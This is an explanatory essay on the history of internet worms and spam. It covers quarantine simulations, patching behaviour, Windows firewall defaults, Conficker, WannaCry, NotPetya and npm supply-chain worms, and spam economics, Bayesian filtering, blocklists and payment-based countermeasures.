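If people were too slow, software might still stop a worm by blocking its traffic inside the network. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how well this could work. They began with a worm like Code Red, assuming that 360,000 machines were vulnerable and that each infected machine made ten attempts a second to infect others. They counted a defense as fully effective if no more than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

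Chance matters a good deal in these simulations, because a worm that finds a few victims early gets a lasting head start. After four hours without any defense, the worm had infected 55 percent of the machines on average, but more than 80 percent in the worst 5 of every 100 runs. The researchers therefore judged each defense by how well it did in at least 95 percent of outbreaks.

They compared two methods. The first blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected. When everyone on the internet used it, it worked only if it blocked each machine within 20 minutes of infection. With these numbers, the equation gives an average of about 20 minutes for an infected machine to find its first victim, so a faster defense blocks most machines before they pass the worm on.

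The second method blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. Defenders needed to identify the worm only once, and they had two hours to do it. The method fails if the worm keeps changing its code, because defenders have to identify each new form separately.

Faster worms leave much less time. Against one that makes 1,000 attempts a second, even the second method has to start within two minutes. How fast a worm spreads depends on its search rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines, so Slammer, with 4,000 attempts a second and 75,000 machines, is equivalent to a worm making about 830 attempts a second in this simulation. That leaves a little over two minutes, assuming that every network takes part.

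In practice, many networks would not filter worm traffic. Moore and colleagues tested partial defenses that took two hours to start, using a July 2001 map of the internet with more than 11,000 separately run networks. When three-quarters of the networks filtered their own customers' traffic, a simulated worm like Code Red still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept infections below 5 percent, because those companies carried most of the traffic between other networks. But nearly all of them would have had to cooperate, and they were competitors in different countries.

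Against a worm ten times faster, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted. These providers covered about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but a fast worm limited to the remaining 1 percent still spreads roughly like an unobstructed worm that makes one attempt a second. At that rate, the number of infected machines would double about every two hours, or ten times in a day.

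These simulations make defense look easier than it is by assuming that software can reliably recognize a new worm and alert every participant at once, and that it never blocks harmless traffic by mistake. But they also make defense look harder by leaving out the congestion that slowed Slammer.

They also leave out any reduction in the number of vulnerable machines. Moore and colleagues expected widespread software flaws to persist and thought prevention alone was unlikely to be enough. But prevention could still help considerably. In their equation, *b* is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so halving that number would double the time defenders had to react.

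## What ended the years of mass worm outbreaks

Software companies had already issued patches for the flaws behind Code Red, Slammer and the other large worms of those years, so the availability of patches does not explain why the outbreaks ended.

| Worm | Patch available | Worm spreading | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red (fast version) | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 23 |
| Slapper | 30 July 2002 | 13 September 2002 | 45 |
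| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 |

Slapper attacked Linux web servers, while Blaster and Sasser attacked Windows. Blaster infected more than 100,000 machines in its first week. After Sasser, more than four years passed before another worm spread on that scale.

### How quickly owners patched

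Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, Moore and colleagues picked 10,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected and checked whether they still had the flaw it exploited. In the last week of July the patched share rose by about 1.5 percent a day, although news reports were warning that the worm would return on 1 August. The share climbed from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm returned. By mid-August owners had patched about 66 percent of the infected machines in Britain and 60 percent in the United States, but only 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. These figures are rough, since many machines did not answer, perhaps because the owner had turned off the web server or the address had passed to another computer.

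Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 web servers from the day a flaw in OpenSSL became public. OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts web traffic, and the flaw let an attacker take over the server. Rescorla tested each server by sending it a message one byte too long. A repaired server rejected the message, while an unrepaired one accepted it without harm.

One week after the announcement, administrators had fixed 23 percent of the servers. After three weeks the repairs had almost stopped, with about 60 percent still vulnerable. Rescorla fitted the vulnerable share, in percent, with the curve

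V = 36·e^(−0.11t) + 60

where *t* is the number of days since the announcement. The first term halves about every six days, so people who were going to act did so quickly. The second term never shrinks. Then the Slapper worm appeared and set off another round of repairs, which was heading for a floor of about a third of the servers. Rescorla concluded that there were three groups of roughly equal size: administrators who act when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until someone exploits it, and those who never act.

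This evidence covers a single flaw and a fairly small sample of sites that Google could find. These administrators should have been better than average, since they had chosen to run security software. Waiting to install a fix was not always foolish, because the first OpenSSL fix contained a mistake that let attackers crash the server, and the developers had to replace it. But administrators could have removed the danger much more easily by changing one setting to turn off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol. No more than ten servers at any time appeared to have it turned off.

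How quickly a server was fixed depended heavily on who ran it. After 27 days, 71 percent of servers in groups of four or fewer were still vulnerable, compared with 15 percent of those at Verio, the largest hosting company in the sample, where one decision protected dozens of machines.

Patching could also be disruptive for organizations that took it seriously. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls that the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week while its staff patched the flaw that Slammer used.

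### The response center and Microsoft's stand-down

The existence of the CERT Coordination Center, the oldest candidate, cannot explain why the outbreaks stopped after 2004, because the center had been running for more than twelve years when Code Red struck. The US Defense Department's research agency set it up at Carnegie Mellon University within weeks of the Morris worm. It gave administrators a place to report attacks and a trusted source of warnings, both of which they had badly lacked in November 1988. But warnings help only if administrators act on them, and many of those Rescorla studied did not.

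Microsoft made its first large change early in 2002, when it halted work on new Windows features for two months while security engineers trained some 8,500 employees to write safer code. Healey thinks this and Microsoft's other security changes reduced the number of vulnerable systems. That is plausible over the long run, but the halt could do little to protect the copies of Windows that people already owned, and Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all came later.

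Serious flaws did not become rare either. In the year after Sasser, Microsoft issued 32 critical bulletins about flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user, according to an analyst quoted in *Sasser* (Naraine, 2005). Attackers could have used these flaws to build new worms, but no large one appeared.

### Protection that owners did not have to choose

Windows XP had included a firewall, a program that blocks unwanted network traffic, since its release in 2001, but it was off by default. Microsoft's *Joe Wilcox on Sasser/Firewalls/XPSP2* reports that most consumers with XP told survey researchers they had no firewall installed. Within days of the Blaster outbreak, Microsoft decided to turn the firewall on by default in new copies of XP, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

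In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update for all Windows XP users. It turned the firewall on in almost all configurations (CISA, *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2*, a 2004 US government alert). Microsoft also closed ports that no program was using and exposed less of the component that Blaster had attacked.

A patch repairs one known flaw. A firewall blocks unsolicited messages before they reach the flawed program, so it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it protects people who will never read a security bulletin.

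It even helps people who don't have one, because hiding vulnerable machines lowers the rate at which each infected machine finds new victims (*b* in the epidemic equation). The table applies this to Code Red, starting from a *b* of 1.8 per hour. The middle row represents patching at the level Rescorla measured before Slapper.

| Vulnerable machines patched or hidden | Machines left to infect | Doubling time | Average time for an infected machine to find its first victim |
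|---|---|---|---|
| None | 359,000 | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 40 percent | 215,000 | 39 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 90 percent | 36,000 | almost 4 hours | 5½ hours |

The last column shows roughly how long people have to clean or disconnect an infected machine before it passes the worm on. Nobody could have done that across the internet in 33 minutes. Five and a half hours could conceivably be enough for a worm like Code Red, because switching off an infected computer for the night removed the worm.

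The same protection would have been less decisive against Slammer. The researchers estimated that each infected machine found about seven victims a minute. With 90 percent of the machines hidden, it would still have found one every 90 seconds or so. The worm would have reached far fewer machines, but no human response could have stopped it. A firewall also cannot hide a server that the public is supposed to use.

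Automatic updates changed the patching curve by patching computers whose owners would otherwise never have done it. Microsoft told Naraine in May 2005 that 200 million consumers were receiving patches automatically, and that use of automatic updating had risen by 320 percent since Service Pack 2. It also said that recovery had taken 38 days after Blaster and five after Sasser. These are the company's own figures, and it did not explain how it decided recovery was complete.

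The best evidence that Service Pack 2 helped comes from worms that were already spreading. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports that Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day in late 2005. Of the copies in Microsoft's study, 79 percent came from the original version of XP, 21 percent from Service Pack 1 and almost none from Service Pack 2. A change in attackers' motives cannot explain this pattern, because Blaster spread automatically and tried to infect every machine it could find.

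The figures cannot separate the effect of the firewall from that of patching, because Service Pack 2 also contained the Blaster patch. A flaw discovered in 2008 is a better test, because no machine had a patch for it beforehand. On XP with Service Pack 2 and later versions of Windows, an attacker could reach this flaw only if the user had disabled the firewall or enabled file sharing, according to eWeek's *Are We Ready for the Windows Server Worm?*. With file sharing on, an attacker could reach it only from the networks where the user was sharing files.

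### Routers, network filters and memory protection

Other protections spread during the same years, and their effects are harder to measure. A home router lets several computers share one internet address. It usually drops incoming messages that none of those computers requested, because it has no record of which computer should receive them. Families who bought a router to share a broadband connection therefore hid their computers from worms without intending to.

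In May 2004 a contributor to *Worms versus Bots*, a thread on the NANOG mailing list for network operators, wondered whether routers were slowing new infections. The contributor asked what share of users had a router, but had no figures.

Internet providers could block worm traffic too. Some temporarily closed the web port during the Code Red outbreak, even though this disrupted legitimate websites. Blocking the ports that Blaster and Sasser used inconvenienced few customers. O'Reilly's *Four Minutes to Infection?* lists providers' filters and home routers among the protections that people often had without knowing it.

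Memory protection acts at a later stage. Many worms broke in with a buffer overflow. They sent a program more data than it had set aside space for, and the computer ran instructions contained in the excess. Service Pack 2 could mark areas of memory as holding only data, so that the processor would not run anything placed there. But in 2004 this worked only on AMD's K8 and Intel's Itanium processors, according to Microsoft's *Here’s why SP2 is such an important update for Windows XP*. Most XP users had neither. Memory protection probably made later worms harder to write, but it reached too few machines to explain the quiet of 2004 and 2005.

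### The turn to profit

Marc Maiffret, whose company had found the Code Red flaw, told Naraine in 2005 that the lull had nothing to do with Microsoft. He thought anyone skilled enough to write a big worm had good reason not to, because outbreaks frighten people into patching.

The patching that followed Code Red's return and the Slapper worm supports his reasoning. An attacker who wants to keep using a flaw has reason to avoid publicity. By the mid-2000s many attackers were making money from botnets, groups of infected computers that they controlled remotely and could rent out to send spam or flood websites with traffic. A botnet is worth most when the computers' owners don't notice the infection, so these attackers had something to lose from publicity.

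Healey describes the same change as the "rise of the professionals". In the 1990s most intruders were amateurs looking for amusement or bragging rights, because there was no easy way to make money from a break-in. They then gave way to criminals and intelligence agencies, who relied more on deception. Healey treats this shift as compatible with the defensive explanation, listing it third after Microsoft's changes and the growth of a security industry that gave companies several layers of defense.

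In 2005, one analyst called the worm-free year a coincidence, which was a reasonable view at the time. Maiffret counted about five major worms in the previous five years. If worms arrived at random at that rate, more than a third of years would have none. But the chance of having none for the four and a half years between Sasser and the next comparable worm would be about 1 percent, so something had changed, though we can't tell what from this calculation.

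The two explanations also reinforced each other. Once firewalls and routers hid most home computers, scanning random addresses found fewer victims, and email attachments or infected websites became a better use of a criminal's time. But the change of motive cannot fully explain the end of the outbreaks, because criminals seeking profit can still release a noisy worm, as the people behind the next big worm did.

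### Conficker

Microsoft patched the 2008 flaw in October, and by November a worm called Conficker was exploiting it. The first version could infect only machines that were unpatched, had their file-sharing ports open to the internet and were not behind a firewall. About a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015).

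A second version, released in late December, could also spread on USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords, which let it get behind firewalls. Inside an office, Windows machines have to accept connections from one another, and a worm finds them much faster than it would on the open internet. Suppose a company's network has 65,536 addresses and 1,000 vulnerable machines. A worm trying six random addresses a second would hit its first victim in about 11 seconds, compared with half an hour for Code Red on the internet.

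Conficker also resisted removal by turning off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites. Each day its copies looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses, so the attackers needed to register only one of them, while the defenders had to block them all. A group that included Microsoft, antivirus companies and internet registries did this almost every day. The group failed twice in March 2009, and the attackers used those failures to install a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day. In April they used part of the botnet to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. The group still kept most of the infected machines out of the attackers' control.

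Asghari and colleagues measured how fast people cleaned up a botnet that its owners had largely abandoned. In most countries the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the worm appeared. From then on it fell by 37 percent a year in the median country, so it halved about every year and a half. After six years, nearly a million machines still carried the worm.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centers to help internet providers warn infected customers. The researchers found no sign that countries with such centers cleaned up faster. Providers may have judged a neutralized worm not worth the cost of contacting customers. Leaving Conficker on a machine was risky, because the machine was open to other attacks. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a program then in criminal use, also had Conficker. The overlap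 was only 6 percent when the researchers compared the lists day by day.

Conficker, like the earlier worms, succeeded mainly because many owners had not installed an available patch. It differed mostly in speed. Slammer made most of its infections in ten minutes, whereas Conficker took weeks or months and had to get around protections that had barely existed in 2003. This gave defenders time to organize, and the attackers gained much less from millions of infected machines than they might have. Judging by Conficker, default protection ended the very fast outbreaks among home computers but left office networks exposed.

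### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two outbreaks in 2017 used that exposure. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and used a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. The US National Security Agency had written a program to exploit the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the program in April. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced many English hospitals to cancel appointments.

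WannaCry spread much like Blaster and Sasser. It needed no help from users, and it scanned both the local network and random internet addresses. Closing the file-sharing port at the edge of a network would have kept it from entering directly from the internet, even without patches, but many organizations had left the port open. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got an answer. The worm slowed sharply within hours because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered that address, which defenders could not have counted on.

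NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers, whom several Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to an accounting program that many companies used to file Ukrainian taxes. Inside a company, it spread with the same leaked exploit and also used passwords collected from infected machines to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could lead to the loss of thousands of patched ones. NotPetya was disguised as ransomware but destroyed data, and it damaged multinational firms such as the shipping company Maersk.

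Like the earlier Windows worms, NotPetya spread to unpatched machines, using a leaked exploit, and like the Morris worm, it also used passwords. But it entered companies through software they trusted rather than by searching the internet for victims, so a firewall that blocked unsolicited connections from the internet was little help.

### A worm in a software registry

The latest worms depend even more on trust. Programmers usually build on ready-made packages downloaded from public registries such as npm, the largest for JavaScript. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm by stealing developers' login credentials and using them to publish infected versions of their packages.

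A variant called ChainDrop appeared on 4 August 2026. That day, Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a software-monitoring company, spotted a malicious change in keyv, a popular npm package, and minutes later saw similar changes to other projects by the same user. According to StepSecurity, a company that protects software-building systems, the attack started in three projects owned by one developer, and the worm had spread by itself to 433 more packages by 13:20 UTC. Its code ran as soon as someone installed an infected package.

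The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports a total of more than 1,300 package versions, which together have two billion downloads a month. This total is consistent with the lower count, because one package can have several infected versions. The download figure reflects how popular the packages normally are, not the number of infections, and automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

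Earlier worms did the most harm to people who were slow to install new software. With ChainDrop, installing the newest version promptly could cause the infection, and no patch could have prevented it, since the worm used valid credentials. People usually cancel a stolen credential at once, but StepSecurity warned that ChainDrop left behind a program that watched for the cancellation and then launched a further attack. Victims had to remove that program before cancelling the credential.

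A week before the outbreak, Ose and Steindler (2026), in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, described months of changes that GitHub, npm's owner, had made to disrupt such attacks and limit their effects. Those changes did not keep ChainDrop from reaching hundreds of packages. But GitHub can change the rules for every package on npm at once, while the defenders of 2001 needed hundreds of thousands of computer owners to act.

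## Why spam paid and how filtering contained it

Many worm-infected computers ended up sending spam, but spam is older than botnets. In April 1994 two Arizona lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, posted an advertisement for their help with the US green card lottery to more than 5,000 discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. Readers were furious, but Canter later said the posting had brought in $100,000 to $200,000. Other advertisers soon did the same by email.

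When the US Congress passed a law on spam in 2003, it cited estimates that spam had grown from 7 percent of email in 2001 to more than half. By the end of the decade, security companies typically put the share between 80 and 90 percent. These companies sold filters and counted the mail that reached their own customers, so the figures are rough, but nobody disputes that spam made up most email within about ten years of the green card posting.

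### The sender's arithmetic

A company that advertises by post pays at least $250 to reach a thousand people, so it needs a fair number of them to respond. In 2008 a spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for about $80. The condition for making money is the same in both cases:

c × m > k

Here *c* is the share of messages that lead to a sale, *m* is the sender's margin on each sale, and *k* is the cost of sending one message. If the margin is $50, letters that cost 25 cents each must produce one sale per 200 sent to break even. Emails that cost $80 per million need only one sale per 625,000.

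For years nobody outside the business knew what *c* was. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a large botnet. Storm's infected computers collected their operators' instructions, including the text of the spam and the list of addresses, through other infected computers that acted as go-betweens. The researchers deliberately infected eight of their own machines to act as go-betweens and changed the instructions that passed through them. Storm still sent the same spam to the same people, but the links now led to websites the researchers controlled.

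One of these sites was a copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but they got an error message when they clicked "Checkout", and the researchers counted each click as a sale. Other emails offered a fake electronic postcard. Storm's postcard software infected the visitor's computer, so the researchers replaced it with a harmless program that only reported that someone had run it.

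They tracked 469.9 million emails in the spring of 2008. The pharmacy campaign, which they followed for 26 days, went like this:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The 28 shopping carts were worth $2,731.88, and all but one contained male-enhancement products. The spammer would probably have kept about half, or around $3.90 per million emails, and passed the rest to the pharmacy. Sending the emails at $80 per million would have cost about 20 times as much as the spammer earned from them.

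Yet the Storm botnet kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators were advertising for themselves, so they paid no one for delivery and their main cost was the wages of two or three good programmers. Extrapolating from the roughly 1.5 percent of the botnet that their machines handled, the researchers estimate that the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. That would have been a good business, but it is far less than the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that one security expert had claimed Storm's spam earned.

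The estimate is based on only 28 sales, so by chance alone the true yearly figure could be anywhere between about $2.3 million and $5 million. Some buyers might also have changed their minds or had their cards refused. Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rate to other campaigns. The fake postcards, which cost the recipient nothing, did much better than the pharmacy, with about one email in 265,000 leading someone to run the program.

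Partial defenses led to more spam because sending it cost almost nothing. If a filter stopped nine out of ten messages, a spammer could make up the loss by sending ten times as many.

### Blocklists and botnets

The first widely used defense was the blocklist, a shared list of the internet addresses of computers known to send spam. Paul Vixie, an American engineer, started an early one in 1997. When a computer tries to deliver an email, the receiving server looks up the sending computer's address and refuses the connection if the address is on the list. This uses very few resources, because the server does not have to accept or read the message.

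Blocklists worked well while spammers used a few machines of their own or badly configured mail servers that would forward anyone's mail. Spammers responded by sending from computers that had no record of spamming. Kanich and colleagues say that the need for such computers drove the creation of large botnets.

Blocklist operators also became faster. The researchers checked Storm's machines against one popular list of four to six million addresses. Of the 40,864 machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on the list at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half. More than three-quarters of the machines that never appeared on the list never reported delivering any spam.

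A blocklist protects only the mail servers that consult it, and many did not. Storm targeted more than 10,000 domains (the part of an email address after the @ sign) heavily enough for comparison. Some accepted nearly all of its spam, whether or not the sending machine was on the list.

Defenders made similar lists of the websites that spam advertised. The operators of another botnet, Rustock, tried to ruin these lists by filling their emails with meaningless web addresses. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 13 million different domains in three months of Rustock's spam, but only 348 in the spam of a botnet called Grum.

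### Filters that learn from examples

The other approach was to examine the message itself. Early filters looked for words such as "Viagra", and spammers began writing "V1agra" instead, as MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounts. Even so, the programmer Paul Graham found that the word "click" alone identified 79.7 percent of the spam he received, though it also appeared in 1.2 percent of his wanted mail. When he added stricter rules to catch the rest, he lost more wanted messages.

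A filter can instead work out the rules from examples. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, gave a program messages that people had already sorted into junk and wanted mail. The program calculated how strongly each word or other feature, such as the type of sender address, indicated junk. In a realistic test, they trained it on one person's mail from the previous year and applied it to the 222 messages that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and misfiled three of the 177 wanted ones.

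The researchers considered the three mistakes harmless. One was a forwarded junk message, and the other two were unimportant news stories. But a person who lost three wanted messages a week would lose about 150 a year, and some would probably matter.

*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reported much better results with a simpler program, which missed fewer than five spams in a thousand and misfiled no legitimate mail. Graham told Haskins in an interview that he had not invented the idea, only a version that worked well and was easy to program. His results came from his own mail, and a programmer's mail contains many words that spammers never use. Still, other programmers quickly adopted the method, and MCP Magazine dates a dramatic change in spam filtering to his article.

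### A worked example

Graham's program first gives every word a probability. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* wanted ones, the probability that a message containing it is spam is

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Suppose a word occurs 400 times in 4,000 spams and 20 times in 4,000 wanted messages. Then *p* is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Graham doubled the count for wanted messages to make the filter more cautious about blocking them. Without the doubling, *p* would be about 0.95.

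For a message with three telling words, the program combines their probabilities:

P = p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

One spam that Graham received contained the words "guarantee", "prices" and "perl", which had spam probabilities of 0.976, 0.936 and 0.01. The probability for "perl" was low because Perl is a programming language that his friends often wrote about. The product of the three probabilities is 0.0091. The product of their complements, 0.024, 0.064 and 0.99, is 0.0015. So *P*, the probability that the email is spam, is 0.0091 / (0.0091 + 0.0015), or about 86 percent. Without "perl", it would be 99.8 percent.

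The method is called naive Bayes because it relies on Bayes' theorem and naively treats every word as separate evidence, even though words such as "guarantee" and "prices" often appear together. The formula also assumes that, before the program looks at any words, a message is equally likely to be spam or not.

The filter then needs a threshold, the probability above which it treats a message as spam. The table shows the result of applying three thresholds to the spam message above and to a wanted email that Graham also analyzed, using two or three words from each.

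| Message | Words counted | Probability of spam | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | guarantee, prices | 99.8% | blocked | blocked | missed |
| Spam | guarantee, prices, perl | 86% | blocked | missed | missed |
| Wanted | color, California | 98% | false positive | false positive | delivered |
| Wanted | color, California, example | 68% | false positive | delivered | delivered |

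The filter blocks all mail, both spam and wanted, at 50 percent and lets all of it through at 99.9 percent.

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to lose a wanted message than to see a spam. Sahami and colleagues used 99.9 percent, which makes sense for someone who thinks losing a wanted message is 999 times worse. Graham used 90 percent but said the choice hardly mattered in practice. His program combined the fifteen most informative words in each message, and with that much evidence, few messages had a spam probability near the middle of the range. More evidence reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one but increases the other.

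### Innocent words and pictures

The word "perl" appeared in that spam by accident, but spammers learned to add innocent words deliberately. Some pasted in passages from novels or news stories, often in white text that readers wouldn't see. In the example above, adding the word "python", the name of another programming language, with a spam probability of 0.01, would have reduced the result from 86 percent to 6 percent.

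Graham had expected spammers to find this difficult, because the most useful words differ from person to person. "Perl" would not help a message past the filter of someone who never wrote about programming. He therefore wanted each user to have a personal filter. He also suggested counting pairs of words, since "special offers" is stronger evidence of spam than "offers".

Altered spellings were less of a problem for learned filters. Hardly anyone writes "V1agra" in a legitimate message, so once users had marked a few examples as spam, that spelling became even stronger evidence of spam than "Viagra".

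Some filters compared each message with copies of known spam, so spammers made every copy different. The operators of the Storm botnet sent their bots templates with gaps, which the bots filled from lists of subject lines and other text. Around 2006, many spammers put their whole message into a picture, so filters that checked words had no text to analyze. By early 2007, some security companies estimated that these picture messages made up between a third and a half of all spam.

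Filter makers added software that could read text in pictures, and spammers answered with speckled backgrounds and crooked letters. Filter makers had more success checking things the spammer could not easily disguise, such as the sending computer and the link that the customer had to click. Picture spam declined later in 2007 but did not disappear. One of the emails that Levchenko and colleagues traced in October 2010 showed a picture of pills with their prices.

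### Pooled data at large mail providers

Graham's plan for personal filters mostly lost out to central filtering by large email providers. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes can see the same link or sending computer turn up in thousands of them within minutes. When the first recipients click "report spam", the provider can remove the message from everyone else's inbox. Spammers can open accounts with the same provider to test their messages, the weakness Graham wanted to avoid, but they cannot learn from a small test how the provider will respond to millions of copies.

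Kanich and colleagues also had Storm's bots send the pharmacy spam to test accounts. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. About one in 760 got through at the researchers' own university department, which used a commercial filter on a fairly permissive setting. These figures come from one campaign by a botnet that filter makers knew well, so they are not a general success rate or a fair ranking of the companies.

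Spam still paid in 2008 despite such good filters because those three providers had only about a sixth of the addresses on Storm's lists, and many small domains seemed to have no effective protection at all. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States. Kanich and colleagues attribute most of these differences to filtering quality and users' knowledge of spam, because people in most countries responded to the pharmacy and the postcards in similar proportions.

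This is a coverage lag like the one for software patches. It shrank as people and companies moved their email to a few large providers, usually because the service was free or convenient. As with the Windows firewall, most users got the protection without choosing it.

### Proving who sent a message

The original email system let anyone write any sender's address on a message, so a spammer could pose as a bank. Engineers developed three standards to prevent this. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against the domain owner's published key. DMARC, which followed in 2012, requires the domain that passes these checks to match the one the reader sees, and lets the owner tell receivers to reject messages that fail.

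For years many senders did not adopt the email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Since February 2024 Google has required all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced similar rules.

Authentication proves which domain a message came from, but a spammer can pass the checks by registering a domain and signing the spam correctly. Authentication still helps because filters can then judge a domain by its past behavior without counting forged mail against it.

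Attackers have therefore tried to send from services that already have a good reputation. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes emails with infected attachments that appeared to come from real industrial companies. The attackers sent them through a well-known cloud provider's servers, so the technical details looked authentic. Other attackers sent links through Google Docs and Google Forms.

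### The CAN-SPAM Act

Governments tried to reduce how much spam was sent. The US CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on 1 January 2004, allowed unsolicited advertising but required senders to use honest subject lines and sender information, give a postal address, and stop writing to anyone who asked them to. The act also overrode most state laws on commercial email, including a California law that would have required the recipient's consent in advance.

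The spam share of email kept rising for years afterward. The act gave prosecutors a new tool, and some large American spammers went to prison. But people who sent spam through hijacked computers were already breaking the law, and many of them lived in countries where they were unlikely to be arrested. The act probably had more effect on ordinary companies, which had reputations to protect and were easy for the authorities to find.

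Graham had noticed that earlier state laws also made some spam easier to filter, because senders who tried to comply added standard paragraphs about how to unsubscribe.

### The McColo disconnection

On 11 November 2008, the two companies that connected McColo, a Californian hosting firm, to the internet cut it off after a *Washington Post* investigation showed them what its customers were doing. Those customers included the operators of six major botnets, who ran their control servers there. After the cutoff, the infected computers still worked but no longer received commands.

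Spamhaus, which runs several blocklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent. Other reported drops ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from companies that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. These companies had already been refusing most of the botnets' messages, so they saw little difference when the messages stopped.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, supports this explanation with records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. After the shutdown, the number of messages stopped by the provider's blocklist fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. The number rejected because they were addressed to people who did not exist fell from as many as 900,000 on some days to about 50,000 a day.

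The drop in spam did not last. McColo got back online through another company for a few hours, and the bots immediately started sending spam again. Spam volumes began to rise after two weeks and were back to their old level in the second half of March 2009, according to Google data reported in *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). eWeek's *Google: It's Hard to Keep Good Spam Down* described an overnight fall of 70 percent followed by a rise of 156 percent. Because that rise started from 30 percent of the original volume, it brought spam back to only about 77 percent of that volume.

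Cutting off one company removed more than half of the world's spam for a few weeks, but the effect was gone after four months. Google's researchers thought spammers had learned from it to build botnets that were harder to disable and to run them below full capacity to attract less attention.

### The payment bottleneck

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a part of the business that spammers could not replace so easily. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion web links from spam, visited the sites and bought more than 100 of the products.

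A single purchase could involve several countries. One email, sent by the Grum botnet, led to a shop called Pharmacy Express. A Russian company had registered the shop's web address, the site was on a computer in Brazil, and the payment page was on another in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

Most of these parts were cheap to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could register another the same day. Taking down the website did little good unless it happened very fast, since most of the visitors that Kanich and colleagues recorded came within 24 hours of the email.

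To accept credit cards, a shop needs a bank to collect the payments, and few banks would do this for sellers of counterfeit pills. Levchenko and colleagues found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, fake luxury goods and software. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) places the three main banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis.

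The researchers proposed that banks issuing cards to Western customers should refuse certain payments to these banks. Investigators could keep the list up to date with a few test purchases. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes the researchers' view that updating the list would be much faster than finding a new bank. This would give the defender the advantage, whereas with blocklists and filters the spammer could usually adapt faster and more cheaply.

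The business also had less room to lose sales than its tiny sending costs suggest. According to slides by Savage (2013), one of the researchers, direct costs such as commissions took 70.8 percent of revenue in the programs that sold goods through spammers, and indirect costs took 12.8 percent, leaving a profit of about 16 percent. If direct costs rise and fall with sales and indirect costs stay fixed, a program would stop making money once it lost about 56 percent of its sales. Spammers can offset a better filter by sending more email, but that doesn't help if customers' payments fail.

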